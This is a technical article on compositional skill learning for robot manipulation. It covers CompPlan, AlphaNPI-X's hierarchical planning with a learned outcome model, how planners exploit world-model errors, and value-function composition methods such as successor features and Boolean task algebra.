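This estimate is correct on average if the model is exact. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever a cube is in place, which happens in 10% of the draws for the first policy and 60% for the second. The weighted average is 0.34 × 0.1 + 0.66 × 0.6, or about 0.43. The two jumps replace about 134 single steps on average.

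CompPlan looks for the first action a₁ and the subgoals z₁ to zₙ that give the highest Q. It can't try every possible subgoal, so it uses random shooting:

1. The model proposes candidate lists of subgoals. For the cube tasks, it draws states that tend to follow one another in the recordings. For mazes, it draws states that the robot would probably pass through on its way to the goal.
2. For each list, the first policy proposes a first action.
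3. The model estimates Q for each candidate by averaging many draws.
4. The robot takes the first action of the best candidate. It can then plan again, or follow the first policy for a while.

With most of the base policies, CompPlan used 1,024 candidates on the four-cube tasks, each a sequence of five policies, with 128 draws for each. That comes to about 655,000 predicted states per decision, so CompPlan needs less interaction but a great deal of computation.

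### What CompPlan achieved

Farebrother and colleagues tested CompPlan on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which a four-legged "ant" walks through mazes or a robot arm rearranges one to four cubes. They ran five kinds of base policy, first alone and then with planning.

| Base policy | One cube, alone | One cube, planned | Four cubes, alone | Four cubes, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions | 90% | 99% | 0% | 76% |
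| Hierarchical cloning (HFBC), which also predicts subgoals | 80% | 97% | 24% | 67% |
| Value learning on recorded actions | 37% | 66% | 1% | 60% |
| Value learning on the policy's own actions | 58% | 91% | 0% | 57% |
| Contrastive learning | 28% | 86% | 0% | 39% |

Behaviour cloning failed completely on four cubes by itself but gave the best average result with planning. It already handled one cube 90% of the time, so it mostly lacked a way to put short behaviours in order. With planning, it solved three of the five four-cube tasks every time, but the other two only 63% and 17% of the time.

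HIQL and SHARSA, two earlier methods that learn during training how to choose subgoals, succeeded on 0% and 9% of four-cube attempts. The fair comparison is with the version of CompPlan that succeeded on 67%, because it used HFBC policies similar to SHARSA's. HFBC's four-cube success rate without planning is 24% in one of the paper's tables and 34% in another, but planning improved on both.

Farebrother and colleagues also compared CompPlan with planning over single actions and with generalized policy improvement, which chooses one policy for the rest of the episode. On long tasks, CompPlan's average relative gains were 201% over action-level planning and 89% over generalized policy improvement. The threefold improvement over action-level planning is strong evidence for predicting in larger jumps, although relative gains can look large when the baseline is close to zero.

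Planning helped much less when the policies lacked the necessary abilities. In the largest maze, it raised HFBC's success rate from 42% to 79%, but behaviour cloning's only from 0% to 3%. *Escaping the One-Step Trap* (2026) isolates this effect in a study of more than 770,000 planning episodes. Planning never succeeded on two of the study's tasks when the available behaviours couldn't reach the necessary subgoals. Adding the missing behaviours raised success by more than 41 percentage points. Each jump still covered about 56 steps, so the improvement came from where the jumps could lead, not from their length.

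Better predictions did not necessarily lead to much better plans. Farebrother and colleagues added a training rule that makes the model's long-range predictions agree with its short-range ones. For one type of policy in the largest maze, this cut the prediction error by 28%, and the model produced fewer futures in which the ant had walked through a wall. Yet success rates rose by only about 5% on average, in relative terms. The researchers explain that the plans relied mainly on shorter jumps, which the model already predicted well enough to tell which candidate plan would end closest to the goal.

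CompPlan supports premise 3 more than premise 1. Its base policies all learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the experiments, all in simulation, tested how well policies combine, not whether a robot can learn them from sparse rewards.

### How a planner exploits a model's errors

An outcome model that is accurate on average can still mislead a planner, because the planner chooses the plan with the best prediction, which may be the best only because its error is large and optimistic. Suppose every candidate plan would leave a block five centimetres from its target, and the predicted distances have random errors with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The shortest of ten predicted distances will average about 3.5 centimetres, and the shortest of 1,000 about 1.8, so a longer search improves the predicted result without improving the actual one.

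Tian, Wen and Li (2026) showed in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that longer searches can produce worse plans. They studied planners that search over motor commands using models that predict features of future camera images. One planner tried 300 action sequences in each round, kept the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and generated similar ones for the next round. Tian and colleagues tested the current plan in a simulator after every round.

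On a task that involved going through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted result kept improving over the 30 rounds of a normal search. The planner solved 122 problems at some point in those rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. The drop was much smaller for an arm moving a cube, from 68% to 64%. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

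The model's predictions were almost no help in identifying plans that would fail. Given one plan that failed and one that worked, comparing their predicted costs identified the failure 51% of the time on the two-room task, which is close to chance. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data helped on that task but slightly reduced success with the cube.

A more effective remedy was to check whether a plan's commands matched its predicted states. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the total movement command that would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner lowered a plan's score when this estimate differed from the planned command, which raised success on the two-room task from 39% to 76%. The original model had learned from faulty position labels. Retraining it on corrected labels raised success to 82%, so bad data had caused much of the problem.

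Planning with skills makes such errors less likely. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) explains that when a planner can choose any motor commands, its model will have to predict the results of sequences unlike anything in the training data. A planner with AlphaNPI-X's 20 atomic skills can't create new movements, but its model can still have to predict what a familiar skill would do from an unfamiliar state. Skills with continuous parameters, such as the exact position for a block, make errors more likely because the planner has more options to search.

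Liang and colleagues used another remedy, which was to train the model on the states that the planner considers. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does the same for plans made of single actions. Using a simulator instead of the learned model doesn't remove the problem, because a search can also settle on a plan that works only under the exact simulated conditions. Many of the card plans that Jung and colleagues discarded had this weakness.

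### What replanning repairs

Replanning limits how much prediction errors accumulate. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a robot that rearranges blocks plans a sequence of skills, carries out only the first, looks at the blocks once they have come to rest, and plans again. Each new plan starts from the observed state, so past errors don't carry over. Without replanning, if each prediction were off by one centimetre in a random direction along a line, the typical error after ten skills would be about three centimetres.

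Replanning, like retrying, works only if the robot can still recover. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the model wrongly predicts that a push will free a stuck block, the robot may push, see that nothing has moved, and choose the same push again. In Tian and colleagues' cube task, the ordinary planner succeeded 70% of the time even with replanning, and their check raised this to 81%.

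Frequent replanning can also help for reasons unrelated to the outcome model. CompPlan normally plans again at every step. When it planned only every five steps, success on four cubes fell from 76% to 71% with behaviour cloning, but from 39% to 0% with contrastive policies. Success with the contrastive policies also fell to 0% when CompPlan planned at every step but no longer chose the first action. Farebrother and colleagues attribute this to how random those policies' actions are. The planner helped there largely by picking a good action at every step, which the policy couldn't do reliably. With behaviour cloning, the policy could run for five steps between plans, which cut the computation to about a fifth.

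## How AlphaNPI-X plans higher-level skills in a learned model

AlphaNPI-X, the system behind the four-block task, learns skills from success signals without demonstrations, learns to predict their outcomes, and then combines them without further interaction. By contrast, CompPlan's policies learned from recordings, and Liang and colleagues planned with skills that engineers had written. InstaDeep (2020), the AI company that built AlphaNPI-X with Google DeepMind and two French research institutions, presented it as a way to solve tasks that need both reasoning and precision. Its planning half came from earlier work on teaching neural networks to run computer programs.

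### Programs that call other programs

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) trained a single neural network to run many programs. The network stores each program as a list of numbers, called its embedding. At every step, it takes the embedding of the current program, a description of the environment and a memory of the steps so far. It then outputs the next program to call and the probability that the current one should end. When one program calls another, the system saves the caller's memory, starts the new program with a blank memory, and restores the caller's memory afterwards, much as ordinary software handles function calls.

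One of the tasks was bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly sweeping through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The network learned from 1,216 execution traces for lists of 2 to 20 digits. Each trace was a complete record of which program should call which at every step. The network could then sort lists of up to about 60 digits. Reed and de Freitas also added a program for finding the largest number in a list. They trained only the embeddings of two new programs and froze everything else, so the network learned the new task perfectly without getting worse at the old ones.

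In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) used traces in which a program calls itself on the rest of the problem. After training on lists of two numbers, the non-recursive version sorted 6.7% of lists of three and no lists of eight. The fully recursive version sorted every test list, up to 90 numbers long.

Both systems needed execution traces, which are very detailed demonstrations. Whoever writes one must already know every call needed to do the task.

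### Success tests instead of traces

*Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaNPI, which removed the need for traces. The user lists the programs to learn, gives each a precondition and a postcondition, and assigns levels that limit which programs may call which. As in AlphaNPI-X, the system is rewarded only for passing the postcondition. In *Towards Compositionality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an article for general readers, Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues describe this as telling the system what to do instead of how to do it.

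AlphaNPI generates its own traces using a look-ahead search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The search tries the calls that the network rates as promising, and the network then learns from the results.

Pierrot and colleagues trained AlphaNPI to sort lists of up to seven digits, or up to four for a recursive version. They then tested it on longer lists, 40 of each length, both with the search and with the network alone.

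| Version | 10 digits | 20 digits | 60 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with search | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Ordinary, network alone | 85% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| Recursive, with search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recursive, network alone | 70% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

Planning therefore mattered after training as well as during it, and so did the hierarchy. Sorting n digits takes about 5n² actions with single pointer moves and swaps, but only 2n calls if the system has already learned to sweep through the list and return to its start. For seven digits, that is 245 actions or 14 calls. With search but only the basic actions, AlphaNPI sorted 94% of lists of three digits, 42% of lists of four and 1% of lists of six.

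During a search, AlphaNPI tried actions in the sorting environment and then reset it. Resetting is easy when the environment is a list of digits, but a robot can't knock over a tower and rebuild it hundreds of times before each decision. Pierrot and colleagues named robot manipulation with an imperfect model as the natural next step, and AlphaNPI-X did this a year later.

### Twenty skills from one policy

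AlphaNPI-X's 20 atomic skills all use the same goal-conditioned policy. The goal-setter turns a skill's name into a goal of 12 numbers, three target coordinates for each of the four blocks. For "stack block 1 on block 2", the targets for blocks 2, 3 and 4 are their current positions, and the target for block 1 is one block height above the position of block 2. If block 2 is at (30, 20, 2.5) in centimetres and the blocks are five centimetres high, the target for block 1 is (30, 20, 7.5).

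The policy always moves the block that comes first in its input, so it doesn't have to work out which block to move. To move a different block, the system rotates the order of the blocks until that one is first. In effect, the arm learns one general skill, putting a block in a given place without disturbing the other three. The 20 skills apply it to different blocks and targets, so the library is less varied than its size suggests.

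Pierrot and colleagues trained the policy in two phases, using hindsight relabelling in both, with the final positions of the blocks as the substitute goal. In the first phase, the goals were random block positions, and the starting states initially made the task much easier. At the beginning of training, the block to be moved started in the gripper in 20% of episodes and under the gripper in another 40%. Each of the other blocks had a 40% chance of starting on top of another one, so the arm encountered stacks before it could build them. Pierrot and colleagues gradually removed this help, and by the end of training every block started at a random position on the table.

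The second phase trained the skills to work in sequence. Each episode used one of the 20 skills, picked at random. Half the episodes started from a fresh arrangement and half from the end state of an earlier episode, as long as the skill's precondition held. The arm was fairly good at single skills after the first phase, but it needed the second to do four moves or three stacks in a row reliably. Pierrot and colleagues tried other proportions of starting states and found that an even split gave the best balance between single skills and sequences.

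This directly supports the second premise, that skills must work from the states other skills leave behind. The remedy also needs no separate training for each pair of skills. On a physical robot, starting from these states would even be easier than arranging fresh starts, since the arm could continue from where it had stopped.

### A model of the robot's own skills

AlphaNPI-X's outcome model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units. It takes the 70-number state and the name of an atomic skill, and predicts the full state 50 steps later. Its training data came from episodes in which the arm ran randomly chosen skills, again with half of the episodes starting from earlier end states. Only the first and last state of each episode were recorded. Pierrot and colleagues tried 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 episodes, and found that 50,000 were enough for good results.

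The model makes one prediction for each skill, without probabilities, and is trained to minimise the squared error of that prediction. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, when stacking blocks, the robot places a block on the stack 80% of the time, and otherwise the block falls to the table, five centimetres lower, with equal chance of landing on any side. The average outcome is a block centred above the stack but one centimetre too low. No real block ends up there, but a success test with a tolerance of five centimetres would accept it, so the model would always predict success for a skill that fails 20% of the time.

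Planning in such a model gives a composer little basis for choosing a safe sequence over a risky one. The composer may also appear to perform better than it does. Pierrot and colleagues caution that their training curves show success predicted by the model, which can differ from success in the simulator.

### One search inside another

The composer, or meta-controller, learns seven higher-level skills by planning in the outcome model. In each training round, the system picks one of the seven at random, draws a starting state and searches for a sequence of calls that satisfies the skill's postcondition. The search runs a series of simulations, each exploring one possible future.

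1. From the current state, the search lists the skills it may call. Their preconditions must hold, and their level must be low enough. It can also call STOP, which ends the current skill.
2. It picks the option with the highest score.
3. If the option is an atomic skill, the outcome model predicts the next state. If it is a higher-level skill, a new search begins inside the first one, with that skill's own postcondition as the test of success. Once the inner search has finished, the outer search treats the whole skill as one step.
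4. When the simulation reaches a state that the search has not visited before, the network estimates the chance of success from there. If the simulation reaches STOP, the postcondition gives the result.
5. The search uses this value to update its estimates for the choices that led there.

The score in step 2 is the sum of three terms, Q + U + L. Q estimates the result of choosing the option, based on the simulations so far. L favours skills close to the current level, so that a complex skill tends to call moderately complex ones instead of going straight to atomic skills. U favours options that the network considers promising or that the search has rarely tried:

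U(a) = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the probability the network gives option a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all options. The constant c, set to 0.5, controls how much the search explores. Suppose the network gives an option a probability of 20%, and the search has made 16 choices from this state. If it has never tried the option, U is 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4. If it has tried the option three times, U is 0.1.

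During training, the search runs 100 simulations before each decision and then chooses the next call at random, favouring the options it tried most. If three options receive 60, 30 and 10 simulations, the first has about a 67% chance of being chosen. The search then continues from the predicted state until it chooses STOP. Each extra call slightly reduces the value of a successful plan, which encourages short plans.

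The network then trains on the results, learning to give each option a probability close to the search's and to predict whether the attempt will succeed. Better predictions make the next search more efficient, and that search provides better training data. AlphaNPI had to learn easy programs before hard ones, but AlphaNPI-X could train on tasks chosen at random. It still learned the single-colour tasks first and then used them in the harder ones.

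### Sorting and stacking four blocks

Pierrot and colleagues show one plan that the composer found during training for CLEAN_AND_STACK, the skill of stacking blocks of each colour in their zone. Blocks 0 and 1 are orange, and blocks 2 and 3 are blue.

| Higher-level skill called | Atomic skills it calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move both orange blocks to their zone | Move block 0 to the orange zone; move block 1 to the orange zone | Both orange blocks are in their zone, unstacked |
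| Stack both blue blocks in their zone | Move block 2 to the blue zone; stack block 3 on block 2 | The blue blocks are finished |
| Stack both orange blocks in their zone | Stack block 1 on block 0 | The orange blocks are finished |

Each of the three skills ends with STOP, and a final STOP ends the whole task. The plan uses five atomic skills, which take 250 motor commands and ten seconds. The composer makes only 12 decisions, four of them at the top level.

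The second and third rows show that the composer's calls for a higher-level skill depend on the predicted state. Stacking the blue blocks in their zone took two atomic skills because neither block was there yet. The same skill for orange took only one because an earlier skill had already moved both orange blocks into their zone.

The plan also includes an unnecessary move of block 1 to the orange zone. The arm later picked the block up again to put it on block 0, so four atomic skills would have been enough.

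### What planning added

Pierrot and colleagues tested every higher-level skill 100 times in the simulator, each time with a new arrangement of blocks. They compared three ways of using the trained composer. In the first, the network chose each skill without search. In the second, the composer planned the whole task in the outcome model, and the arm carried out the plan without changes. In the third, the composer planned again after every atomic skill, starting from the state the arm had actually reached.

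| Higher-level skill | Network alone | Planning | Planning and replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move both blocks of one colour to their zone | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| Stack both blocks of one colour in their zone | 82% | 92% | 94% |
| Move every block to the zone of its colour | 2% | 54% | 63% |
| Stack each colour in its zone | 1% | 25% | 38% |
| Stack all four blocks in any order | 2% | 19% | 31% |

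AlphaNPI-X almost always failed the three tasks with four blocks when it didn't plan, and succeeded moderately often when it did. At test time it runs only five simulations per decision, although some of these start further searches. CompPlan predicts about 655,000 states before each decision. AlphaNPI-X needs so few simulations because it chooses from a short list of named skills and its network predicts which of them are promising.

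Replanning helped on all three of the harder tasks, by 9 to 13 percentage points. With 100 runs each, any one of these gains could be partly luck, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce all three. Pierrot and colleagues explain that the observed states drift from the predicted ones, especially in long plans. Replanning also lets the arm repeat a skill that has failed.

They also trained two versions of DDPG, the algorithm behind the atomic skills, to do the higher-level tasks directly with motor commands. One used hindsight relabelling and received the desired final position of every block, which AlphaNPI-X's composer did not have. Both scored 0% on every task. This confirms how hard the tasks are to learn from a success-only reward. But neither baseline had the atomic skills, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning from that of having the skills.

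Pierrot and colleagues included a fairer baseline in a shorter version of the paper, presented at a workshop in December 2020. They gave PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the same atomic skills and outcome model as AlphaNPI-X. On the single-colour tasks, PPO succeeded 42–72% of the time, compared with 90–93% for AlphaNPI-X without replanning. On the four harder tasks in that version, PPO succeeded at most 1% of the time, and AlphaNPI-X 17–50%. Skills and a model are therefore not enough on these tasks without a good way to search for combinations of skills.

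AlphaNPI-X's performance also varied widely in the workshop results. It moved every block to the right zone 50% of the time, with a reported spread of ±21 points, and stacked each colour in its zone 17% of the time, with a spread of ±11 points.

### Why four blocks are harder than two

Building a tower of four blocks takes three successful stacking moves. If the moves were independent and equally reliable, a 31% success rate for the tower would mean that each move worked about 68% of the time (0.68³ ≈ 0.31). To build the tower 90% of the time, each move would have to work about 96.5% of the time.

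However, the assumption of equal reliability is almost certainly wrong. The arm stacked two blocks of one colour in their zone 94% of the time, so it could put one block on another at least that often. If the first stack of the tower also works 94% of the time, the second and third must average only about 57%. Pierrot, Perrin and colleagues note in *AlphaNPI-X*, a web page about the system, that any wrong move can make the tower fall. The arm also has less room for error higher up, because each block rests on one that may already be slightly out of place.

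The tasks that combine both colours show a similar loss. Moving one colour to its zone works 95% of the time, so moving both should work about 90% of the time, but it succeeds only 63% of the time. Stacking one colour in its zone works 94% of the time, so stacking both in their zones should work about 88% of the time, but it succeeds only 38% of the time.

AlphaNPI-X therefore performs worse when it combines skills that work well alone. Part of the loss comes from drift away from the predicted states, since replanning recovers some of it. The arm may also disturb the first pair of blocks while it works on the second, or the composer may fail to find a good plan because it has more possibilities to search. Pierrot and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause, so it's unclear whether better skills, a better model or a longer search would help most.

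### Where the practice went

AlphaNPI-X interacts with the simulator only to train the skills and the outcome model. At two seconds per episode, its total practice time is as follows.

| Stage | Episodes | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic skills | 700,000 | About 16 days |
| Outcome model | 50,000 | About 28 hours |
| Composer | None | None |

The composer learned the seven higher-level skills in two days of computing on ten processor cores, without moving the simulated arm. Combining skills is meant to avoid this further practice with the arm, and adding another higher-level skill would require more computation and a new success test.

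Pierrot and colleagues compare their total of 750,000 episodes with earlier work. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 160,000 episodes for each single-object task, and a 2019 system that learned only to stack four blocks needed about 2.5 million. AlphaNPI-X learned to stack four blocks and do six other tasks with less than a third as many episodes as the 2019 system. But the comparison leaves out success rates, and AlphaNPI-X has not yet mastered stacking, since it builds the tower in only 31% of attempts.

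AlphaNPI-X used nearly all of its interaction with the environment to learn the atomic skills. A better composer could therefore do little to reduce the practice needed, although it could use the learned skills better.

### What people and the simulator supplied

AlphaNPI-X learned without demonstrations, but Pierrot and colleagues specified the skills, their levels, and their preconditions and postconditions. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the earlier system, AlphaNPI, had already objected that it traded one kind of strong supervision for another. The objection applies equally to AlphaNPI-X. Still, the trade is a good one when recognising success is easier than describing how to achieve it, as with stacking blocks.

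A second reviewer doubted that every useful subprogram has a meaningful success test, since some only set up the conditions for others. In a cluttered kitchen, for example, a robot might have to push things aside to make room, and how much room is enough depends on what it will do next. The four-block library avoids this problem because each of its skills leaves the blocks in an arrangement that is easy to define.

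The goal-setter mattered less than the postconditions that test whether a skill succeeded. In the workshop version, the policy received only the skill's name and had to learn where the blocks should go. For relabelling, the system checked which skills' postconditions the final state satisfied and treated the episode as an attempt at one of those skills. AlphaNPI-X still did well on the single-colour tasks without target coordinates, but it relied even more on the postconditions.

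Training also relied on the simulator to place blocks in the gripper at the start of early episodes, restore the end states of previous episodes, and give the exact position, rotation and velocity of every block. The outcome model learned from these exact states too, so it would need retraining, or at least testing, with positions estimated from a camera. Pierrot and colleagues ran no trials on a physical robot. AlphaNPI-X therefore provides evidence for the first four premises but not for the fifth. Even for the first four, the evidence is limited by success rates that fall sharply as plans get longer.

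The library would also grow quickly with more objects, because the system treats every combination of blocks as a separate skill. Going from four blocks to ten would increase the stacking skills from 12 to 90 and the moving skills from 8 to 20. *Learning compositional programs with arguments and sampling* (2021) extends AlphaNPI with programs that take arguments, so that one "stack" program could apply to any two blocks. It also notes that AlphaNPI's programs have no loops or variables, which limits the tasks they can express.

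Pierrot and colleagues consider the hand-written library the main limitation. As a next step, they propose having the system discover useful skills during training and learn them without supervision. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system from NVIDIA and four American universities, similarly builds its own library by writing robot control programs and saving the reusable parts. It succeeded on 31% of a set of long tasks it had not seen before, compared with 4% for earlier methods.

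## Combining skills by logic and by their value functions

AlphaNPI-X and CompPlan search through sequences of skills and predict where each one will lead. Another family of methods computes the new behaviour directly from value functions the robot has already learned. Their composer is a formula, such as a weighted sum or a logical expression. These methods need no outcome model, because a value function already accounts for what happens later. Applying the formula takes little computing, but the stored values must be accurate and the formula must be able to express the new task.

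### Reward as features and weights

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward for each step into two parts:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The features φ₁, φ₂ and so on describe what happened in the step, such as whether an orange block landed in a bin. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on set what each event is worth in the current task. For every skill, the robot learns how much of each feature it can expect in total, with later steps discounted as usual. These totals, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, are the skill's successor features. They obey the Bellman equation with a feature in place of the reward, so ordinary value-learning algorithms can estimate them. The value of the skill in any task is then

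Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

When the task changes, only the weights change, so the robot can compute the value of each old skill in the new task without further practice. Generalized policy improvement then combines the skills by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them.

Suppose a robot has one orange block and one blue block. With its orange skill, it puts the orange block in a bin in 10 steps and then stands still. With its blue skill, it does the same with the blue block in 20 steps. Each block has one feature, which is 1 on the step when that block lands in the bin. With γ = 0.99, the successor features at the start are (0.91, 0) for the orange skill and (0, 0.83) for the blue one.

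| Worth of orange, blue | Orange skill | Blue skill | What the robot does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | Orange, then blue | 1.66 |
| 1, −1 | 0.91 | −0.83 | Orange only | 0.91 |
| 1, 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | Blue, then orange | 1.74 |

In the first task, the robot starts with the orange block because the orange skill has the higher value. Once the block is in the bin, that skill's value drops to 0 and the robot switches to the blue skill. It therefore collects both blocks, which neither skill does alone.

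Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is at least as good as the best single skill in every state, provided the values are exact. If the values are off by up to ε, the combined policy can be worse than the best single skill by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 200 times the error, so an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 2, more than either block is worth. A second theorem limits the gap between the combined policy and the best possible policy for the new task. This limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the closest weights the robot has practised, so it is tighter for tasks that resemble old ones.

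The last row of the table shows why the combined policy may not be the best one. Taking the orange block first would give 1.81 instead of 1.74. The robot doesn't choose this order because it values each skill as if it would follow that skill forever. CompPlan, which evaluates switches between skills in advance, did much better than generalized policy improvement on long tasks.

Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate the value of a switch from the same kind of stored quantities. If the robot follows skill A from state s until it reaches state u, and then follows skill B, the value is

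V(s) = V_A(s) + D × [V_B(u) − V_A(u)]

where D is the average discount by the time the robot reaches u. In the example, u is the state with the orange block in the bin. D is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, so the value is 0.91 + 0.90 × (0.99 − 0) ≈ 1.81, which is correct.

In their experiments, a learned policy used this calculation to choose subgoals for a simulated four-legged ant in a maze. This raised success from 70% to 87% in a medium maze and from 37% to 66% in a large one, but success stayed at 1% in the largest. They had to leave out the V_A(u) term because it was hard to learn accurately.

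The first test of successor features on an arm involved no objects and was much simpler than manipulation. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach 4 of 12 target positions, and it also got better at reaching the other eight. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers supplied a dense measure of progress. In a separate navigation test, an agent that learned its own features performed well sooner than one given exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active almost everywhere and so acted like a dense reward.

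### Inferring a task from labelled states

Zero-shot reinforcement learning develops this idea in two ways. The system learns the features from recordings that contain no rewards, and it trains one policy that takes the weights as an input, in place of a handful of separate skills. To set a new task, someone attaches rewards to a sample of recorded states. The system finds the weights that best reproduce those rewards by least squares, which minimises

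Σ [r(s) − φ(s) · w]²

where φ(s) · w is the weighted sum of the features in state s. The policy then receives these weights and acts, with no practice of the new task.

One widely used version, called forward-backward representations, learns two networks, F and B. As Stojanovic and Proutiere describe it, the product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how much time the robot will spend in state s′ after taking action a in state s, relative to how common s′ is in the recordings. The list of numbers z identifies the task. For a single goal state g, z is B(g), and for other rewards it is the average of r(s)B(s) over the recorded states. The value of an action is F(s, a, z) · z. If the estimates were exact, the resulting policy would be the best possible for any reward that is a weighted sum of the numbers in B. In practice, one pair of networks has to represent the environment's behaviour for every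 task, which is hard in complex environments.

A sparse reward makes it harder to infer the weights. Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, note that in sparse-reward tasks fewer than 1% of recorded steps have a nonzero reward. Their system fits 50 weights to 10,000 labelled states per task, so fewer than 100 of those states would be successes. Some features will match those few successes by chance. If the elbow happened to be bent in most of them, for example, the fit would give some weight to a bent elbow. This blurs the predicted reward. In a maze, it stayed high across almost the whole room that contained the goal, which gave the ant little indication of where in the room to go. If the recordings contained no successes, every label would be zero and the fit could not identify the task.

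Their remedy is a penalty during training that makes each state activate only a few features strongly. ("Sparse" in the system's name refers to these features.) The penalty raised average success from 38% to 48% across nine sets of tasks from OGBench, the benchmark used to test CompPlan. The gains were largest in mazes. The following results are for five of the nine methods on the four sets that use a robot arm.

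| Method | One cube | Two cubes | Scene | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-JEPA, without the penalty | 34% | 4% | 38% | 16% |
| Sparse-TD-JEPA, with the penalty | 46% | 6% | 43% | 22% |
| HILP, with features based on travel time | 74% | 20% | 44% | 3% |
| BYOL-γ, with features that predict future features | 79% | 3% | 14% | 19% |
| Forward-backward | 50% | 3% | 13% | 5% |

The penalty helped on all four sets, but HILP and BYOL-γ did far better with one cube, and no method succeeded more than 20% of the time with two cubes. A sharper reward may not explain the improvement on the puzzle, because neither version's predicted reward tracked the distance to the goal when Nakshbandi and colleagues varied the number of labels.

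These figures fall well short of dependable manipulation, even in simulation. Labelling states requires no interaction, but the policy that receives the weights must already be able to do the task, and the drop from one cube to two suggests that it often can't.

### "And", "or" and "not"

Weighted sums suit tasks in which each event has its own reward. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) instead combines value functions with logical operators, for tasks such as "fetch something that is blue and not square".

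Ordinary value functions don't contain enough information for this, because they reflect only the best goal from the current state. A robot that can fetch blue objects and can fetch squares may know what the nearest of each is worth, but neither has to be a blue square. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore used goal-conditioned action values, Q(s, g, a). While the robot aims for goal g, ending at any other goal brings a large penalty. It learns how to reach every goal and what each one is worth in the task. The logical operations are then

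- A or B: the larger of Q_A and Q_B
- A and B: the smaller of Q_A and Q_B
- not A: Q_all + Q_none − Q_A

where Q_all comes from a task in which every goal is wanted, and Q_none from one in which none is.

Suppose each move subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, ending at a wanted object adds 2, and ending at an unwanted one subtracts another 0.1. The table gives the value of heading for each of four objects.

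| Object | Moves away | All | None | Blue | Square | Not square | Blue and not square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Blue circle | 6 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Purple square | 4 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Purple circle | 5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

For the blue square, the "not square" value is 1.8 + (−0.3) − 1.8 = −0.3. Its "blue" value is 1.8, and the smaller of the two is −0.3. Only the blue circle has a high value in the last column, so the robot goes there, even though the blue square is much closer.

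Two base tasks such as "blue" and "square" divide the objects into four groups: blue squares, other blue objects, other squares, and everything else. A task can include or exclude each group, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. K base tasks give up to 2^(2ᴷ) possible tasks, which is 256 for three base tasks and 65,536 for four.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested all 16 combinations in a small grid of four rooms. They also trained neural networks on images from a video game to collect blue objects and to collect squares. Combining the two value functions let the player collect objects that were blue or square, blue and square, or exactly one of the two, with no further training.

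### Sixteen tasks from four goals

The number of tasks makes the method look more powerful than it is. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that, under the original assumptions, each goal's values in any task are the same as its values in either the "all" task or the "none" task. In the table above, every number in the last four columns also appears under "All" or "None" in the same row. A robot therefore needs only two value functions, however many goals there are. To combine tasks, it works out which goals are wanted and looks up the matching values.

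In effect, the robot has learned to reach four kinds of object and heads for whichever wanted one is easiest to reach. This is useful, but a goal-conditioned policy with a list of acceptable goals would do nearly the same thing. The logic also can't produce an end state that the robot has never learned to reach. If the robot has separately learned to put block 1 on block 2 and block 3 on block 1, the "and" of these tasks is a tower of three. Taking the smaller of the two tasks' values will work only if the tower was already among the goals in training.

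### Which assumptions a robot arm breaks

The theorem that makes these combinations exact requires several assumptions besides the absence of discounting. Nangue Tasse and colleagues write that navigation and manipulation tasks typically have the required form, with one environment and many possible goals. A robot arm satisfies only some of the theorem's assumptions.

| Assumption | For a robot arm |
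|---|---|
| All tasks share the same states, actions and physics | Holds for one arm and a fixed set of objects, but not when a new object arrives |
| The same action in the same state always has the same result | Fails on real hardware, where grasps slip and blocks topple |
| Tasks differ only in the reward for ending at each goal | Holds for success-only rewards, but not if a task also forbids touching a glass on the way |
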